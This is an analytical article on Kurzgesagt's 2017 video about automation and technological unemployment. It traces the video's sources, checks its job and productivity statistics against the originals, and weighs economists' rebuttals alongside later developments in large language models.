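# Kurzgesagt's 2017 video "The Rise of the Machines – Why Automation is Different this Time"

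## What the video argues and where its material came from

Kurzgesagt, German for "in a nutshell", is a Munich animation studio that Philipp Dettmer founded in 2013. It makes short explanatory films, mostly about science, and its English-language YouTube channel has more than 25 million subscribers. The channel released "The Rise of the Machines – Why Automation is Different this Time" on June 8, 2017, according to the episode guide in Moviefone's *Kurzgesagt*. TwinMind's *The Rise of the Machines* lists the video's length as 10 minutes and 57 seconds.

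Kurzgesagt argues that in the information age, automation (using machines or software to do tasks that people did before) destroys jobs faster than innovation creates them. If that continued, the result would be lasting unemployment, known as technological unemployment. People have feared this since the early factories, but earlier waves of machinery did not cause it, so much of the script explains why the past is a poor guide. A sequel on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions, followed on December 7, 2017.

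### The argument in order

The narrator starts by asking viewers how long it will be before machines do their jobs better than they do, then cites a statistic from "a 2013 study" that almost half of all US jobs could be automated within two decades. Dailymotion has a transcript of the narration beside a reposted copy of the video.

Kurzgesagt first describes how innovation affected work in the past. It raised labour productivity, or output per hour worked. Old jobs disappeared, but new and often better ones replaced them, and living standards rose for most people. Workers moved from farms to factories and later from factories to services.

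The narrator says "the rules were different" in the information age. New industries are booming but employ few people, which Kurzgesagt illustrates by comparing the headcounts of Google and Netflix with those of General Motors and Blockbuster. Older industries have also stopped creating new jobs. Cars created millions of jobs a century ago because they required new roads, suburbs and suppliers. That expansion is largely finished, and electric cars will not restart it. Even if the internet is as important as electricity, it has not created enough jobs to match population growth or replace those it eliminated.

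None of this depends on clever machines. It would hold, if it holds at all, had software stopped improving in 2017. The middle of the video adds a separate argument about machine learning, which means building software that acquires a skill from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. It goes roughly like this:

- People have prospered by dividing labour, so that jobs became more and more specialised.
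- Machines are bad at complicated jobs and very good at narrow, predictable tasks, a task being one distinct piece of work.
- A complicated job, examined closely enough, is a long series of narrow, predictable tasks.
- People now record almost everything they do, at work included, and software can learn the tasks from those records.
- Once it has learned them, many workers will have "no further room to specialize".

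Software also costs nothing to copy, while every extra factory robot has to be built. Kurzgesagt concludes from this that people who do complex work on computers might lose their jobs sooner than the remaining factory workers. It gives the example of a program that manages freelancers while learning from them, and lists threatened occupations from radiologists to burger flippers.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Many jobs do break down into tasks, but those tasks may not all be predictable, and a machine that can do most of them may not be able to do the job. This difference between automating tasks and automating whole jobs also explains much of the dispute over the "almost half" figure.

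The video then returns to employment statistics. The narrator says that job creation in the United States has weakened since 1973, and that total hours worked did not grow between 1998 and 2013 although output did. The narrator concludes that "productivity is separating from human labor". Kurzgesagt also argues that an economy must keep creating jobs because the world's population is growing, although the figures that follow are all American.

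Economists often object that arguments of this kind commit the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken assumption that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. Kurzgesagt does not make that assumption outright, since it acknowledges at the start that innovation used to create plenty of work. But it treats a growing population only as people who need jobs, when they are also customers. The narrator considers customers later, asking who will buy what the machines produce if fewer people have decent work. He imagines a small class of very rich machine owners dominating everyone else, then says that modern automation could instead drastically reduce poverty and inequality.

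Kurzgesagt hedges its forecasts, saying that jobs "could potentially" be automated, office workers "might be out of work", "the machines might really take our jobs", and a bad outcome is "far from certain". It says without hedging that machines are taking over jobs much faster than in the past and that new industries are not creating enough work, and it ends the video with "the machines are not coming. They are already here." These unhedged claims are mostly about 2017 and the years before it, so they are easier to check than the forecasts.

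### Two books and an earlier video

The YouTube description of Kurzgesagt's *The Rise of the Machines*, as preserved in a copy of the video, lists two books "used for this video", Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots* (2015) and Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's *The Second Machine Age* (2014). It also links to a study of job automation.

Ford, a software entrepreneur, is the more pessimistic writer. In the past, workers displaced from farms by machines found jobs in factories, and those later displaced from factories found jobs in services. Ford argues that this pattern won't repeat because information technology enters every industry at once, leaving displaced workers no unaffected sector to move into. He expects educated people to suffer too, since much professional work is routine enough for software to learn, so he doubts that more schooling will solve the problem. His other main argument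 is that automation reduces demand. A company that automates saves on wages, but the economy as a whole loses customers because workers are also consumers and machines are not. Ford proposes a guaranteed income as the remedy.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee, who were both at MIT, begin from the same advances but are much more optimistic about them. They argue that digital technology does for mental power what the steam engine did for muscle power. They divide the effects into "bounty", meaning more and cheaper goods and services, and "spread", meaning widening gaps in income and wealth. They worry about spread because a typical worker can fall behind while average output per person rises. They still expect people to keep an advantage for some time in generating ideas and in complex communication, and they want workers to learn to work alongside machines. Their proposals are mostly conventional,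 such as better schools, more support for new businesses and more public research. For the longer run, they prefer a negative income tax, which tops up low earnings, to a basic income, because they think work has value beyond pay.

The disagreement is about whether enough new work will appear. Ford thinks it probably won't. Brynjolfsson and McAfee think it can if governments act, and that the harder problem is who gets the gains. Kurzgesagt sides mostly with Ford. The worry that businesses will lack customers comes from him, as does the idea that workers will have no other jobs to move to. The video's hopeful last minute is closer to *The Second Machine Age*.

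Kurzgesagt's video also had a predecessor on YouTube, the fifteen-minute "Humans Need Not Apply," which CGP Grey, another maker of explanatory videos, released on August 13, 2014. Grey mainly compares people to horses, which lost their jobs to cars and other "mechanical muscles" and got no new ones, and argues that "mechanical minds" could now do the same to people. Grey says bots could replace at least 45% of jobs and notes that unemployment in the Great Depression was 25%. Grey also used wording close to Kurzgesagt's later title. VICE's *Why Automation Today Is Like Computers in the 1980s* quotes Grey as saying "This time is different." Ford wrote about the video in the Huffington Post a week after its release, and by June 2026 it had more than 18 million views. Grey argues almost entirely from what machines can do, and Kurzgesagt added the employment figures and, based on them, the claim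 that the damage had already begun.

### The study behind "almost half of all jobs"

The "2013 study" is *The Future of Employment*, by two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne. They estimated how susceptible 702 US occupations were to "computerisation" and concluded that about 47% of US employment was at risk.

Frey and Osborne labelled only 70 of the 702 occupations by hand. They held a workshop with machine-learning researchers at Oxford's engineering department and gave a 1 to the occupations they judged automatable and a 0 to the rest. They worked from O\*NET, a US government database that describes what each occupation involves. emptywheel's *The Future of Work Part 4* (2017) quotes their account of the procedure, in which they call the labels subjective and say they arrived at them by "eyeballing" the listed tasks.

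Frey and Osborne chose nine O\*NET measures of abilities they thought would be hard to automate, in three groups: perception and manipulation, creativity, and social intelligence. In Osborne's slides, a dishwasher is at the risky end of the social intelligence scale because the job needs little of it, and a public-relations specialist is at the safe end. The creativity scale runs from court clerk to fashion designer, and the manipulation scale from telemarketer to surgeon. Frey and Osborne trained a statistical model, a Gaussian process classifier, on the 70 labelled occupations to estimate how the chance of a 1 changes with the nine scores. The model assumes that occupations with similar scores should get similar answers. They then used it to estimate that probability for each of the 702 occupations.

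Frey and Osborne classed an occupation as high-risk if its probability of automation was above 0.7. The 47% is the share of American workers in those occupations.

To test the model, they repeatedly trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the other half. It scored close to 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. But the test measured only agreement with the workshop's opinions, so it could not show whether those opinions were right about the future.

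Frey and Osborne's 47% is an estimate of what would become technically possible to automate over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two", not a forecast of unemployment. They did not estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, and the figure leaves out wages, the price of the machines, regulation and the creation of new jobs. The NZ Herald says such estimates address how much work technology could take over if cost did not matter and the only goal were to automate as much as possible. In later terminology, the figure counts exposed occupations, those in which AI can do a large share of the tasks, whether or not anyone has lost a job. Kurzgesagt's "could potentially be automated" is consistent with this, though "the next two decades" is more definite than the original wording. Counted from 2013, the two decades end around 2033.

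The study also fits poorly with the video's later warning to people who do complex work on computers. Kurzgesagt opened with Frey and Osborne's number, but they found that the risk of automation fell as wages and education rose, so in their 2013 model mainly low-paid work was at risk.

Some critics dispute the labels. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* lists occupations on which the workshop and the model disagree. The experts labelled restaurant servers as not automatable, but the model gave them a 94% chance of automation. The experts gave the same label to managers in transport, storage and distribution, and the model gave them a 59% chance. This kind of classifier allows for errors in its labels, so its results can differ from them, and some of those results may be correct. But these were supposed to be the occupations whose labels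 the experts felt surest of. The think tank adds that choosing cases on which all the experts agree doesn't remove a bias they share.

Other researchers objected to scoring whole occupations. In a 2016 working paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey in which individual workers reported what they did in their jobs. Frey and Osborne's model gives bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98% risk of automation, but about three-quarters of the clerks in the survey did work that involved teamwork or face-to-face contact. When Arntz and colleagues scored workers on the tasks each one reported, the share of jobs at high risk fell to 9%, both in the United States and on average across 21 OECD countries.

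Part of that gap comes from the cut-off. Both teams counted only jobs with more than a 70% chance of automation. Frey and Osborne's occupations cluster near 0 and 1, while individually scored workers land mostly in the middle, so a change of method moves tens of millions of American jobs across that threshold. Frey and Osborne replied that the lower estimate also depends on personal traits such as education and sex. They have a point, since a taxi driver with a doctorate is no harder to replace with a driverless car than one without. A 2018 OECD study by Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini put the figure at 14%. The lower figures are probably the better guide to how many whole jobs the technology of the mid-2010s could replace, but they rest on expert guesses about machines, as the 47% does.

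The approach remained in use after ChatGPT appeared. Researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania estimated how much work the technology could affect, and Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could automate the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs. The New Statesman complained that one such paper, published alongside GPT-4, relied on the same "faulty prediction techniques" that Frey and Osborne had used.

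Frey and Osborne returned to the subject after the public gained access to large language models (LLMs), machine-learning systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can write, program and carry out computer work. In 2024, the *Brown Journal of World Affairs* published what they called a reappraisal, *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*, they found that generative AI had widened the scope of automation further but would also make many jobs easier for people with lower skills. They expected companies to mostly keep a human involved because the models invent facts, and to be slow to use them where mistakes have serious consequences. They also expected that creative workers were more likely to face new competitors and lower pay than to be replaced.

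They also expected remote jobs to be easier to automate than jobs done in person, which is closer to Kurzgesagt's warning about computer work. Otherwise their tone was calming. In October 2023 they published a short article, *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*, and Frey told Fortune (2023) that the technology suited "sequels rather than breakthroughs". They also thought it worked best in structured places such as automated warehouses, and less well on the open road. These judgements were about the systems of 2023, and the ones about originality and open roads have not held up well.

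### How the video spread, and what Kurzgesagt said in 2019

Several websites quickly shared the video. Futurism posted it as just released and summarised its thesis approvingly. Jason Kottke's weblog, in *posts about Martin Ford*, summarised the argument and named the two books as its main sources. FlowingData's *Why automation is different this time* (2017) shared the video on July 28 with a few lines of introduction. A fan's post on the blogging site Steemit, *The Rise of the Machines by Kurzgesagt*, called the research impeccable, reported that the video had taken nine months to make, and recommended Grey's video alongside it.

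Coverage of the video sometimes dropped its qualifications. The narrator says that machines might take our jobs, but Laughing Squid's *How the Efficiency of Machine Learning Can Eliminate the Need for Human Employees* says that machine-learning systems "will eventually replace the need for human employees".

Less than two years later, Kurzgesagt publicly questioned some of its older work in "Can You Trust Kurzgesagt Videos?", which Know Your Meme's *Kurzgesagt* dates to March 3, 2019. The narrator described a process in which experts check a script early on and, ideally, different experts check it again near the end, then admitted that "it would be dishonest to say that we've always worked this way". The studio deleted two videos from 2015, which had 31 million views combined according to Clearer Thinking (2019). It had written the script for one, on the European refugee crisis, in a single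 Sunday afternoon. For the other, on addiction, it had relied on one contested source and consulted no scientists.

Kurzgesagt did not mention the automation video in that statement. The video's listed sources are stronger than those of the addiction video, though two popular books and one working paper fall short of the standard the studio now advertises. In *Let's create together!*, a page for potential partners, the studio promises that all its videos are based on scientific papers and that experts double-check them. The automation video stayed in circulation, and Class Central's *Futurism* lists it in a Kurzgesagt playlist of the same name, alongside videos about moon bases and Dyson spheres.

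## The claim that new industries create too few jobs

To argue that new industries employ too few people, Kurzgesagt cites the headcounts of four companies and statistics for the American economy as a whole. Most of the figures come from real sources, though several differ slightly from the originals, and the data for nearly all of them end in 2013 or earlier.

### General Motors and Google, Blockbuster and Netflix

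The narrator says that General Motors employed more than 800,000 workers in 1979 and "made about US$11 billion", while Google made about $14 billion in 2012 with 58,000 workers. The comparison comes from Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots*, and Goodreads' *Rise of the Robots Quotes* reproduces the passage. Ford gives GM nearly 840,000 workers and Google fewer than 38,000. The narrator doesn't mention that Ford is comparing profits or that he adjusted GM's for inflation.

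In its annual report for 2012, Google listed 53,861 full-time employees, so Kurzgesagt's 58,000 is a few thousand too high. According to Digital Commerce 360, 37,544 of the 53,861 worked for Google proper and the rest for its Motorola businesses, which Ford apparently left out. Google's net income that year was $10.74 billion, so the $14 billion must be a broader measure, perhaps profit before tax.

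The narrator switches to revenue to compare Blockbuster, with $6 billion and 84,000 employees in 2004, to Netflix, with $9 billion and 4,500 employees in 2016. These numbers are better supported. Blockbuster (2005) reported revenue of $6.05 billion for 2004, and Netflix's *Form 10-K* for 2016 lists about 4,500 full-time staff, roughly 1,300 of them temporary.

The switch matters because viewers who hear "made" both times may think GM's $11 billion was its sales. GM's 1979 sales were more than $66 billion, according to Workplace Insight's *Business success is increasingly less related to employment levels*. That is roughly $200 billion in 2012 prices, about four times Google's revenue. By the video's numbers, Google earned around eighteen times as much profit per worker as GM. Its revenue per worker was only about four times GM's. Fortune (2017) made a similar correction two weeks after the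 video came out. Facebook, Alphabet and Apple seemed to have nearly matched the 1996 revenue of Detroit's three big carmakers, but fell far short after adjusting for inflation.

| Company and year | Workers | Revenue | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors, 1979 (in 2012 dollars) | 853,000 | about $209 billion | about $245,000 |
| Google, 2012 | 53,861 | $50 billion | about $930,000 |
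| Blockbuster, 2004 | 84,000 | $6 billion | about $72,000 |
| Netflix, 2016 | 4,500 | $9 billion | about $2 million |
| Netflix, 2025 | 16,000 | $45 billion | about $2.8 million |

The newer companies do need far fewer people for each dollar of sales, but that doesn't settle whether they create fewer jobs. One objection is that the companies were at different stages. GM was seventy years old in 1979, while Google had been public for eight years in 2012. Michael Mandel, an economist at the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, compared companies at the same stage in *A Historical Perspective on Tech Job Growth* (2017). He counted years from each company's stock-market launch or, for older firms, from incorporation. In its fifth year, Google had 20,222 employees, and GM had 20,042 at the same stage. Amazon passed 300,000 in its twentieth year, compared with about 209,000 for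 GM at that stage.

Mandel's method favours the newer firms in one respect. The American workforce was several times larger in 2016 than in the 1920s, so the same headcount is a smaller share of it. But Google's later growth supports his basic point. Its parent company, Alphabet, had about 182,000 employees at the end of 2023, its twentieth year by Mandel's count, not far below GM's total at the same stage.

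Netflix has also grown, to about 16,000 full-time employees at the end of 2025, according to Medici List. Its *Q4 25 Shareholder Letter* reports revenue of $45 billion for the year. Staff more than tripled in nine years while revenue rose fivefold, so Netflix now has more revenue per worker than when Kurzgesagt used it as an example. The headcount may have fallen since, because Fortune reported in October 2026 that Netflix was making its biggest layoffs in four years.

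A comparison of two companies also omits people who work for them indirectly. Netflix told investors that it buys programmes from outside studios and rents computing from cloud companies. The camera crews and technicians at those businesses aren't among its 4,500 employees. But Blockbuster didn't make the films it rented out either, so counting the studios would close only part of the gap. GM's operations supported hundreds of thousands of jobs in related industries, according to Workplace Insight, so adding suppliers could make Google look worse beside GM.

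The jobs that customers' savings support are even harder to trace. People who pay less to watch films at home can spend the difference on restaurants or haircuts, but the jobs this supports don't appear in the accounts of Netflix or Blockbuster.

Kurzgesagt's example of itself has the same weakness. The narrator says the studio reaches millions of people with a full-time team of 12, whereas a television station with that audience would need many more employees. But a television station fills a schedule all day and runs its own distribution, while Kurzgesagt spent months on a single video and left the distribution to YouTube's engineers. The studio's team has since grown to about 70.

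### The 194 billion hours

National statistics avoid these problems because they count the suppliers and the restaurants as well. The video's most striking national statistic is that US workers worked 194 billion hours in both 1998 and 2013, although output rose 42%. It comes from a May 2014 article by Shawn Sprague, an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The narrator follows the article closely, including its points that the US gained thousands of new businesses and 40 million people over the same period.

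The narrator attributes the 194 billion hours to "US workers" in general, but Sprague counted only the business sector. That sector excludes government, nonprofit organisations and household staff, so the total leaves out public school teachers and nurses at nonprofit hospitals.

The choice of years also exaggerates the stagnation. When Sprague's article appeared, the economics blog Conversable Economist called the comparison a bit unfair, because 1998 was near the top of the dot-com boom and in 2013 the economy was still sluggish after the Great Recession. Based on Sprague's quarterly data, hours worked in 2007 totaled an estimated 202 billion, about 4% more than in 2013. They then fell by a tenth in two years, and by the end of 2013 had regained about two-thirds of the loss.

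Kurzgesagt made a real slowdown in the growth of hours worked look like no growth at all. Hours grew by around 4% from the boom of 1998 to the eve of the recession, which is still weak, since the population grew by about 9% in the same nine years.

Sprague's figures are a bigger problem for the video. If machines were taking over jobs "much faster than they were in the past", as the narrator says, output per hour should have been rising faster than in the past. It rose by 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1973, when jobs were plentiful, but by 2.7% a year from 2000 to 2007 and 1.7% a year from 2007 to 2013. The one large jump, 5.6% in the year to the end of 2009, happened because employers cut hours while output had nearly stopped falling.

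Ford (2015) has a partial answer to this in *Rise of the Robots*. He cites the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, who found that 92% of the job losses in mid-range occupations happened within a year of a recession. On this account, companies dismiss people in a slump, then find that software lets them manage without rehiring. Automation therefore happens during recessions, and one cannot simply subtract their effects from the figures. Jaimovich and Siu also found that the jobs created in recoveries were mostly in low-wage work such as retail and food preparation. Workers who move into less productive jobs pull down average productivity, which could hide some automation. But if that happened, machines were changing the kind of work people did more than the amount of it.

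According to Slashdot's *Robots Appear To Raise Productivity Without Causing Total Work Hours To Decline*, the economists Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied industrial robots from 1993 to 2007 and found that the robots raised productivity and wages without a significant effect on total hours worked. But they found some evidence that low-skilled workers and, to a lesser extent, middle-skilled workers lost work.

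The years after 2013 are a better test, and Kurzgesagt could have seen some of the data. US employers had about 136 million people on their payrolls in 2013, about 146 million when the video came out in June 2017, and about 152 million at the end of 2019. The number fell sharply during the pandemic, then recovered and reached about 158 million in 2025. The average working week hardly changed, so total hours rose as well.

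### Jobs since 2000

The narrator also says that the 2000s were the first decade in which the number of American jobs did not grow. Ford, who got the statistic from a January 2010 Washington Post story, says more carefully that this had not happened since the Great Depression. The decade happened to end when employment was close to its lowest point after the financial crisis. The number of jobs had grown by 5.8% by the end of 2007, and Ford estimates that without the crisis it would have grown by about 8% over the decade. That would still have been less than half the growth of the 1980s or the 1990s.

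So job growth had slowed before the crash, and the crash brought it to zero. Growth then picked up again. It was slower in the 2010s than in any decade from the 1940s to the 1990s, but employers still added about 22 million jobs, an increase of 17%.

Kurzgesagt dates the decline in job creation to 1973. But Ford gives that year as the peak of the typical worker's pay, and says that the number of jobs rose by 27% over the 1970s. Kurzgesagt may have applied a date from the wage statistics to the employment statistics.

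The narrator adds that the country needs "up to 150,000" new jobs a month to keep up with population growth. Ford gives a range of 75,000 to 150,000, depending on assumptions. Elsewhere he uses a million a year, near the bottom of that range. Even at 75,000 a month, he finds that the 2000s fell about 9 million jobs short. The number needed depends on how many people want work, so it falls when a large generation retires or fewer immigrants arrive. By 2025 most estimates were well under 100,000 a month.

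Ford's evidence on people leaving the workforce is stronger, because he looks separately at those aged 25 to 54, who are mostly too old to be students and too young to retire. The share of them working or looking for work fell from about 84.5% in 2000 to just over 81% in 2013, and about half of the fall in participation came before the financial crisis. If information technology was steadily pushing people out of work, this share should have kept falling as the technology improved, but by 2024 it was back to about 84%.

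The video's last job statistics are about new graduates. The narrator says that their wages had been declining for a decade and that up to 40% had to take jobs that don't require a degree. Ford's figure is "up to 50 percent". According to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the share of recent graduates in such jobs has been around four in ten for most of the time since 1990, and it was already at that level before most offices had the internet. The share did rise after 2001, and Ford reports that the incomes of young workers with only a bachelor's degree fell by nearly 15% between 2000 and 2010. Conditions for graduates therefore did get worse after 2001, but Kurzgesagt's 40% is a normal level and can't show that anything new was happening.

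### Davies's rebuttal

Four days after the release, Antony Davies (2017), an economist at Duquesne University, wrote in *Automation Is Not “Different This Time,” and That’s a Good Thing* that the video makes two "fatal errors". The first, he says, is giving too much weight to what people can see. When cars arrived, people could see farriers and blacksmiths losing their work but could not picture Jiffy Lube or Uber. Since the printing press and the compass, he argues, people have thought that their own time was different.

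Some historical evidence supports Davies, including an episode that Ford himself describes. In March 1964, a committee that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal warned President Johnson that automation would soon cause mass unemployment. Unemployment was just over 5% at the time and fell to 3.5% by 1969. Ford answers that the committee may have warned too early, when computers were still primitive. He compares economists who trust the historical record to people who thought before 1903 that humans could not fly.

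Both predictions are hard to disprove, because someone who predicts mass unemployment can always say that it is still coming, and Davies can always say that nobody has imagined the new jobs yet. The Information Technology & Innovation Foundation (2013), a Washington think tank, went further than Davies and called automation "absolutely no threat to overall employment", which past experience cannot establish. Kurzgesagt's claim that the shortfall had already begun is easier to test than any of these, and on that point the growth in jobs after 2013 favours Davies.

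Davies also objects that the video confuses work with consumption. Most people work largely because they need the pay, so a job is a burden they accept in order to consume. Davies therefore sees producing 42% more in the same 194 billion hours as good news and says Kurzgesagt "has it backward", since Americans got more cars, phones, houses and films without any extra work.

This is right, but 42% overstates the gain because the population grew by about 15% over those years. Output per person rose by about 24%. Hours worked per person fell, and whether that was a benefit depends on who stopped working. The World Economic Forum's *Why US workers shouldn't fear a robot taking their job* (2016) presents shorter hours as one of the rewards of automation and notes that US employees work 1,790 hours a year, compared with 1,371 in Germany.

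After 2007, Americans worked fewer hours mainly because fewer of them had jobs, not because they took the gains from higher productivity as longer holidays. In Sprague's data, employment at the end of 2009 was 8% lower than three years earlier, while the average working week was only about 2% shorter. Most of the people who lost hours had lost their jobs. Others had retired or stayed in education, as the Conversable Economist noted, and Davies's optimistic reading may be correct for many of them.

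### Does the video commit the lump-of-labour fallacy?

Davies's point about unseen jobs is the usual answer to the lump-of-labour fallacy, though he doesn't use the term. One of Sprague's examples can illustrate the fallacy. A factory's workers make 20 cars an hour, and after new machinery and some training they make 30. If customers wanted no more cars than before, the factory would need a third fewer hours. The fallacy is to conclude that the economy has lost those hours for good.

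The factory may cut its prices and sell more cars. Buyers can spend what they save on something else, workers may get a raise, and the owners can spend or invest their profits. All of this creates demand for labour, usually far from the factory.

New demand may not replace all the lost hours, although economists who reject the lump-of-labour fallacy sometimes write as though it must. A laid-off car worker may also be unable to do the jobs it creates. Kurzgesagt argues that new work is appearing too slowly, which one can believe without assuming that the amount of work is fixed, so the video mostly avoids the fallacy. Its weakness is that the evidence for a lasting shortfall came largely from one bad decade.

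The video comes nearest to the fallacy when it compares companies. By comparing Blockbuster's 84,000 employees with Netflix's 4,500, Kurzgesagt invites viewers to see almost 80,000 lost jobs, and doesn't consider where customers spent the money they saved. The video also leaves out spending by a growing population, but that omission may matter less, because more customers don't guarantee more work. The United States gained 40 million people between 1998 and 2013, yet hours worked in the business sector barely grew.

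### Who receives the income?

The narrator's closing question about who will do the buying is also the best reply to Davies, who writes that "we" have 42% more of everything. According to Sprague, the income from higher productivity can go to workers as pay, to businesses and their owners as profits and capital gains, and to governments as revenue. All three can gain at once, but the 42% figure doesn't show how much each received.

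Ford argues that owners took most of the gains from rising productivity. In his figures, productivity rose by 254% between 1948 and 2011, while the hourly compensation of ordinary private-sector workers rose by 113%, and nearly all of the gap opened after the mid-1970s. An ordinary private-sector worker earned about $767 a week in 1973 and $664 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Labour's share of national income fell from around 65% after the war to around 58%, although that share includes the salaries of chief executives and star athletes. The economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found a significant decline in labour's share in 38 of the 56 countries they studied, and attributed it to cheaper and better capital goods, often a result of advances in computing.

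Part of the gap between pay and productivity depends on how one measures inflation. Statisticians usually adjust wages for consumer prices and productivity for prices across the whole economy, which includes a lot of computer equipment that is rapidly getting cheaper. Ford acknowledges that the gap "narrows significantly" when both are adjusted with the same index, though he thinks doing so understates the inflation workers face. He also considers trade with China, the growth of finance and the decline of unions as causes, and concludes that information technology played a significant but "not necessarily dominant" part. Kurzgesagt mentions none of these other causes.

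The shortage of customers had not appeared by 2013, since the extra 42% of output was sold. But sales can hold up for a long time while most families gain little. Ford reports that the top 5% of households already accounted for nearly 40% of consumer spending.

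## The claim that machine learning will take over complex work

Kurzgesagt's employment figures described the past, but its warning that office workers might lose their jobs before factory workers was a prediction.

### From predictable tasks to whole jobs

An insurance claims handler, for example, does several different tasks in what looks like a single skilled job. The handler reads a claim, looks up the policy, compares photographs of the damage with the repair estimate, calculates a payment and writes a letter. By Kurzgesagt's reasoning, a program could learn each of these tasks from the insurer's records of thousands of old claims and its staff's decisions on them, and the insurer could then run copies of the program in every office.

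The idea comes from Ford's book. Ford writes that knowledge-based jobs may be more vulnerable than lower-skill jobs that involve physical manipulation, because automating knowledge work takes only software. He describes employers that record every keystroke, and a system Google tried to patent in 2013 that would study a person's old emails and write replies in the same style.

The abilities of LLMs have developed in largely this order. They became good at writing, programming and analysing documents while robots were still struggling with ordinary physical work. The video describes a machine learning one task from records of that task, whereas developers train an LLM to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of books, websites and computer code. They then train it further on examples written by people, ratings of its answers and problems with checkable solutions. The same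 model can then do parts of thousands of jobs, even for an employer that has no records of the work. Instead of breaking the claims handler's job into steps beforehand, a manager can describe it in a paragraph and leave the steps to an agent, an LLM that can operate other software and carry out a long series of actions.

The video came closest to anticipating LLMs when the narrator said that people had created "by accident" a huge library from which machines could learn. That is a fair description of the internet's role in their training, though the video's examples were shopping, weather and medical records. Ford's book contains two better clues that the video left out. He quotes Franz Och, who led Google's translation work, on the "very, very large language models" his team had built. He also quotes the neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said that deep learning would improve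 if people kept "making it bigger and faster".

The narrator also says that software can be replicated "instantly and for free." Copying a model does cost almost nothing, but running it takes a lot of computing power. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). These are list prices, which may be well above what the computing costs OpenAI, but many office workers earn less than $2,400 in a week.

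### The software that hired freelancers

The narrator gives the real example of a San Francisco company whose project-management software is meant to eliminate middle managers. The company is almost certainly WorkFusion, which Ford describes in nearly the same terms, although he places it in the New York City area.

WorkFusion's software sorted a project's tasks into those it could automate, those suitable for freelancers and those that needed the client's own professionals. It advertised the freelance work on sites such as Elance and Craigslist, managed the hiring and distributed the tasks. It tested people's accuracy by mixing in questions with known answers, and it tracked measures such as typing speed. The finished work served as training data, so the software could gradually automate more of the tasks.

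The narrator says the software cuts costs by about 50% in the first year and another 25% in the second. Ford gives the same figures but writes that WorkFusion "has found" them, so they are the company's claims about its own product. They are also ambiguous. Work that used to cost $100 would cost $37.50 after two years if the second cut applies to what remains after the first, or $25 if it applies to the original cost.

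Ford also describes an early project for a client that had to update about 40,000 records. The client's own staff had done this once a year at nearly $4 a record, or roughly $160,000. With WorkFusion, the client paid 20 cents a record and updated them every month, for $96,000 a year. The price of an update fell by 95%, but the yearly bill fell by only about 40% because the client bought twelve times as many updates. Kurzgesagt mentions neither this case nor the possibility that customers buy more of a service when automation makes it cheaper.

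The automation company UiPath bought WorkFusion in early 2026. By then WorkFusion was selling AI agents that help banks screen customers and check for money laundering, according to TNW's *UiPath pushes deeper into financial services with WorkFusion acquisition* (2026). It had raised $386.5 million from investors and its clients included Deutsche Bank, according to AlleyWatch's *UiPath Acquires WorkFusion to Expand AI Agent Portfolio for Financial Crime Compliance* (2026). WorkFusion had therefore moved from managing freelancers to selling software that does the work, but in one specialised part of banking.

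The narrator's line that "the freelancers are teaching a machine how to replace them" fits a newer business better than it fits WorkFusion. AI developers pay doctors, lawyers, programmers and other professionals to write difficult problems, solve them and grade a model's answers, often through intermediaries such as Mercor and Surge AI. Mercor said in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors a total of more than $1.5 million a day. These professionals know that their job is to train the model, whereas WorkFusion's freelancers produced training data as a by-product of a client's project. What the model learns from the professionals can also be useful to every employer in their field.

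### Tasks, jobs and what happens when no tasks are left

Economists usually reply that machines automate tasks, not jobs. *The economic effects of automation aren't what you think they are*, a 2019 FAQ for Reddit's r/economics forum, makes this point first and also answers CGP Grey's comparison of people with horses. Horses had only about three economic uses, and engines took over two. People do around 20,000 tasks, by O\*NET's count, and automating one may change a job without abolishing it. The FAQ gives the example of spreadsheets. The United States had two million bookkeepers in 1985 and has since lost about half, but the number of accountants and auditors doubled to roughly 1.8 million.

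Automation reduces the total work in a business unless sales rise enough to make up for the hours saved on each unit. Suppose a company sells 100 units of a service that takes 10 hours a unit, for a total of 1,000 hours. If automation cuts the time to 6 hours a unit, the company needs only 600 hours at the same level of sales, and it has to sell 167 units to bring the total back above 1,000. If the price falls in proportion to the hours, customers spend about as much on 167 units as they did on the original 100, so automation creates work in that business only if the lower price makes customers spend more on the service overall.

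Sometimes sales don't grow enough to keep workers in their jobs as productivity rises. The economist Daniel Susskind said in a lecture at Gresham College in London that British farms produce about five times as much as in 1860 with a tenth of the workers. Output per worker therefore rose about fiftyfold, and sales would have had to rise as much to keep everyone on the farm. The former farm workers found jobs elsewhere because there were many other tasks that machines could not do.

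The reply gets weaker as machines take over the remaining tasks. If each unit took one hour of labor, the company in the example would have to sell 1,000 units to need the original 1,000 hours, and at six minutes a unit it would have to sell 10,000. If units took no labor, selling more of them would create no work. People would then need jobs in other businesses, which would have to have tasks that people do better or more cheaply than machines.

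In *A World Without Work*, Susskind (2026) applies this reasoning to the whole economy. In the past, he says, technology made up for the jobs it destroyed by making the remaining workers more productive, enlarging the economy and creating new products. These changes helped workers because people were still better than machines at much of the work that needed doing. He uses chess to warn that this advantage may not last. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov argued that a person and a computer together would beat any computer alone, and a 2005 tournament seemed to prove him right. In 2017 Google's AlphaZero, after a day of playing against itself, beat the best existing chess program without losing any of a hundred games, and it was hard to see what a human partner could have added.

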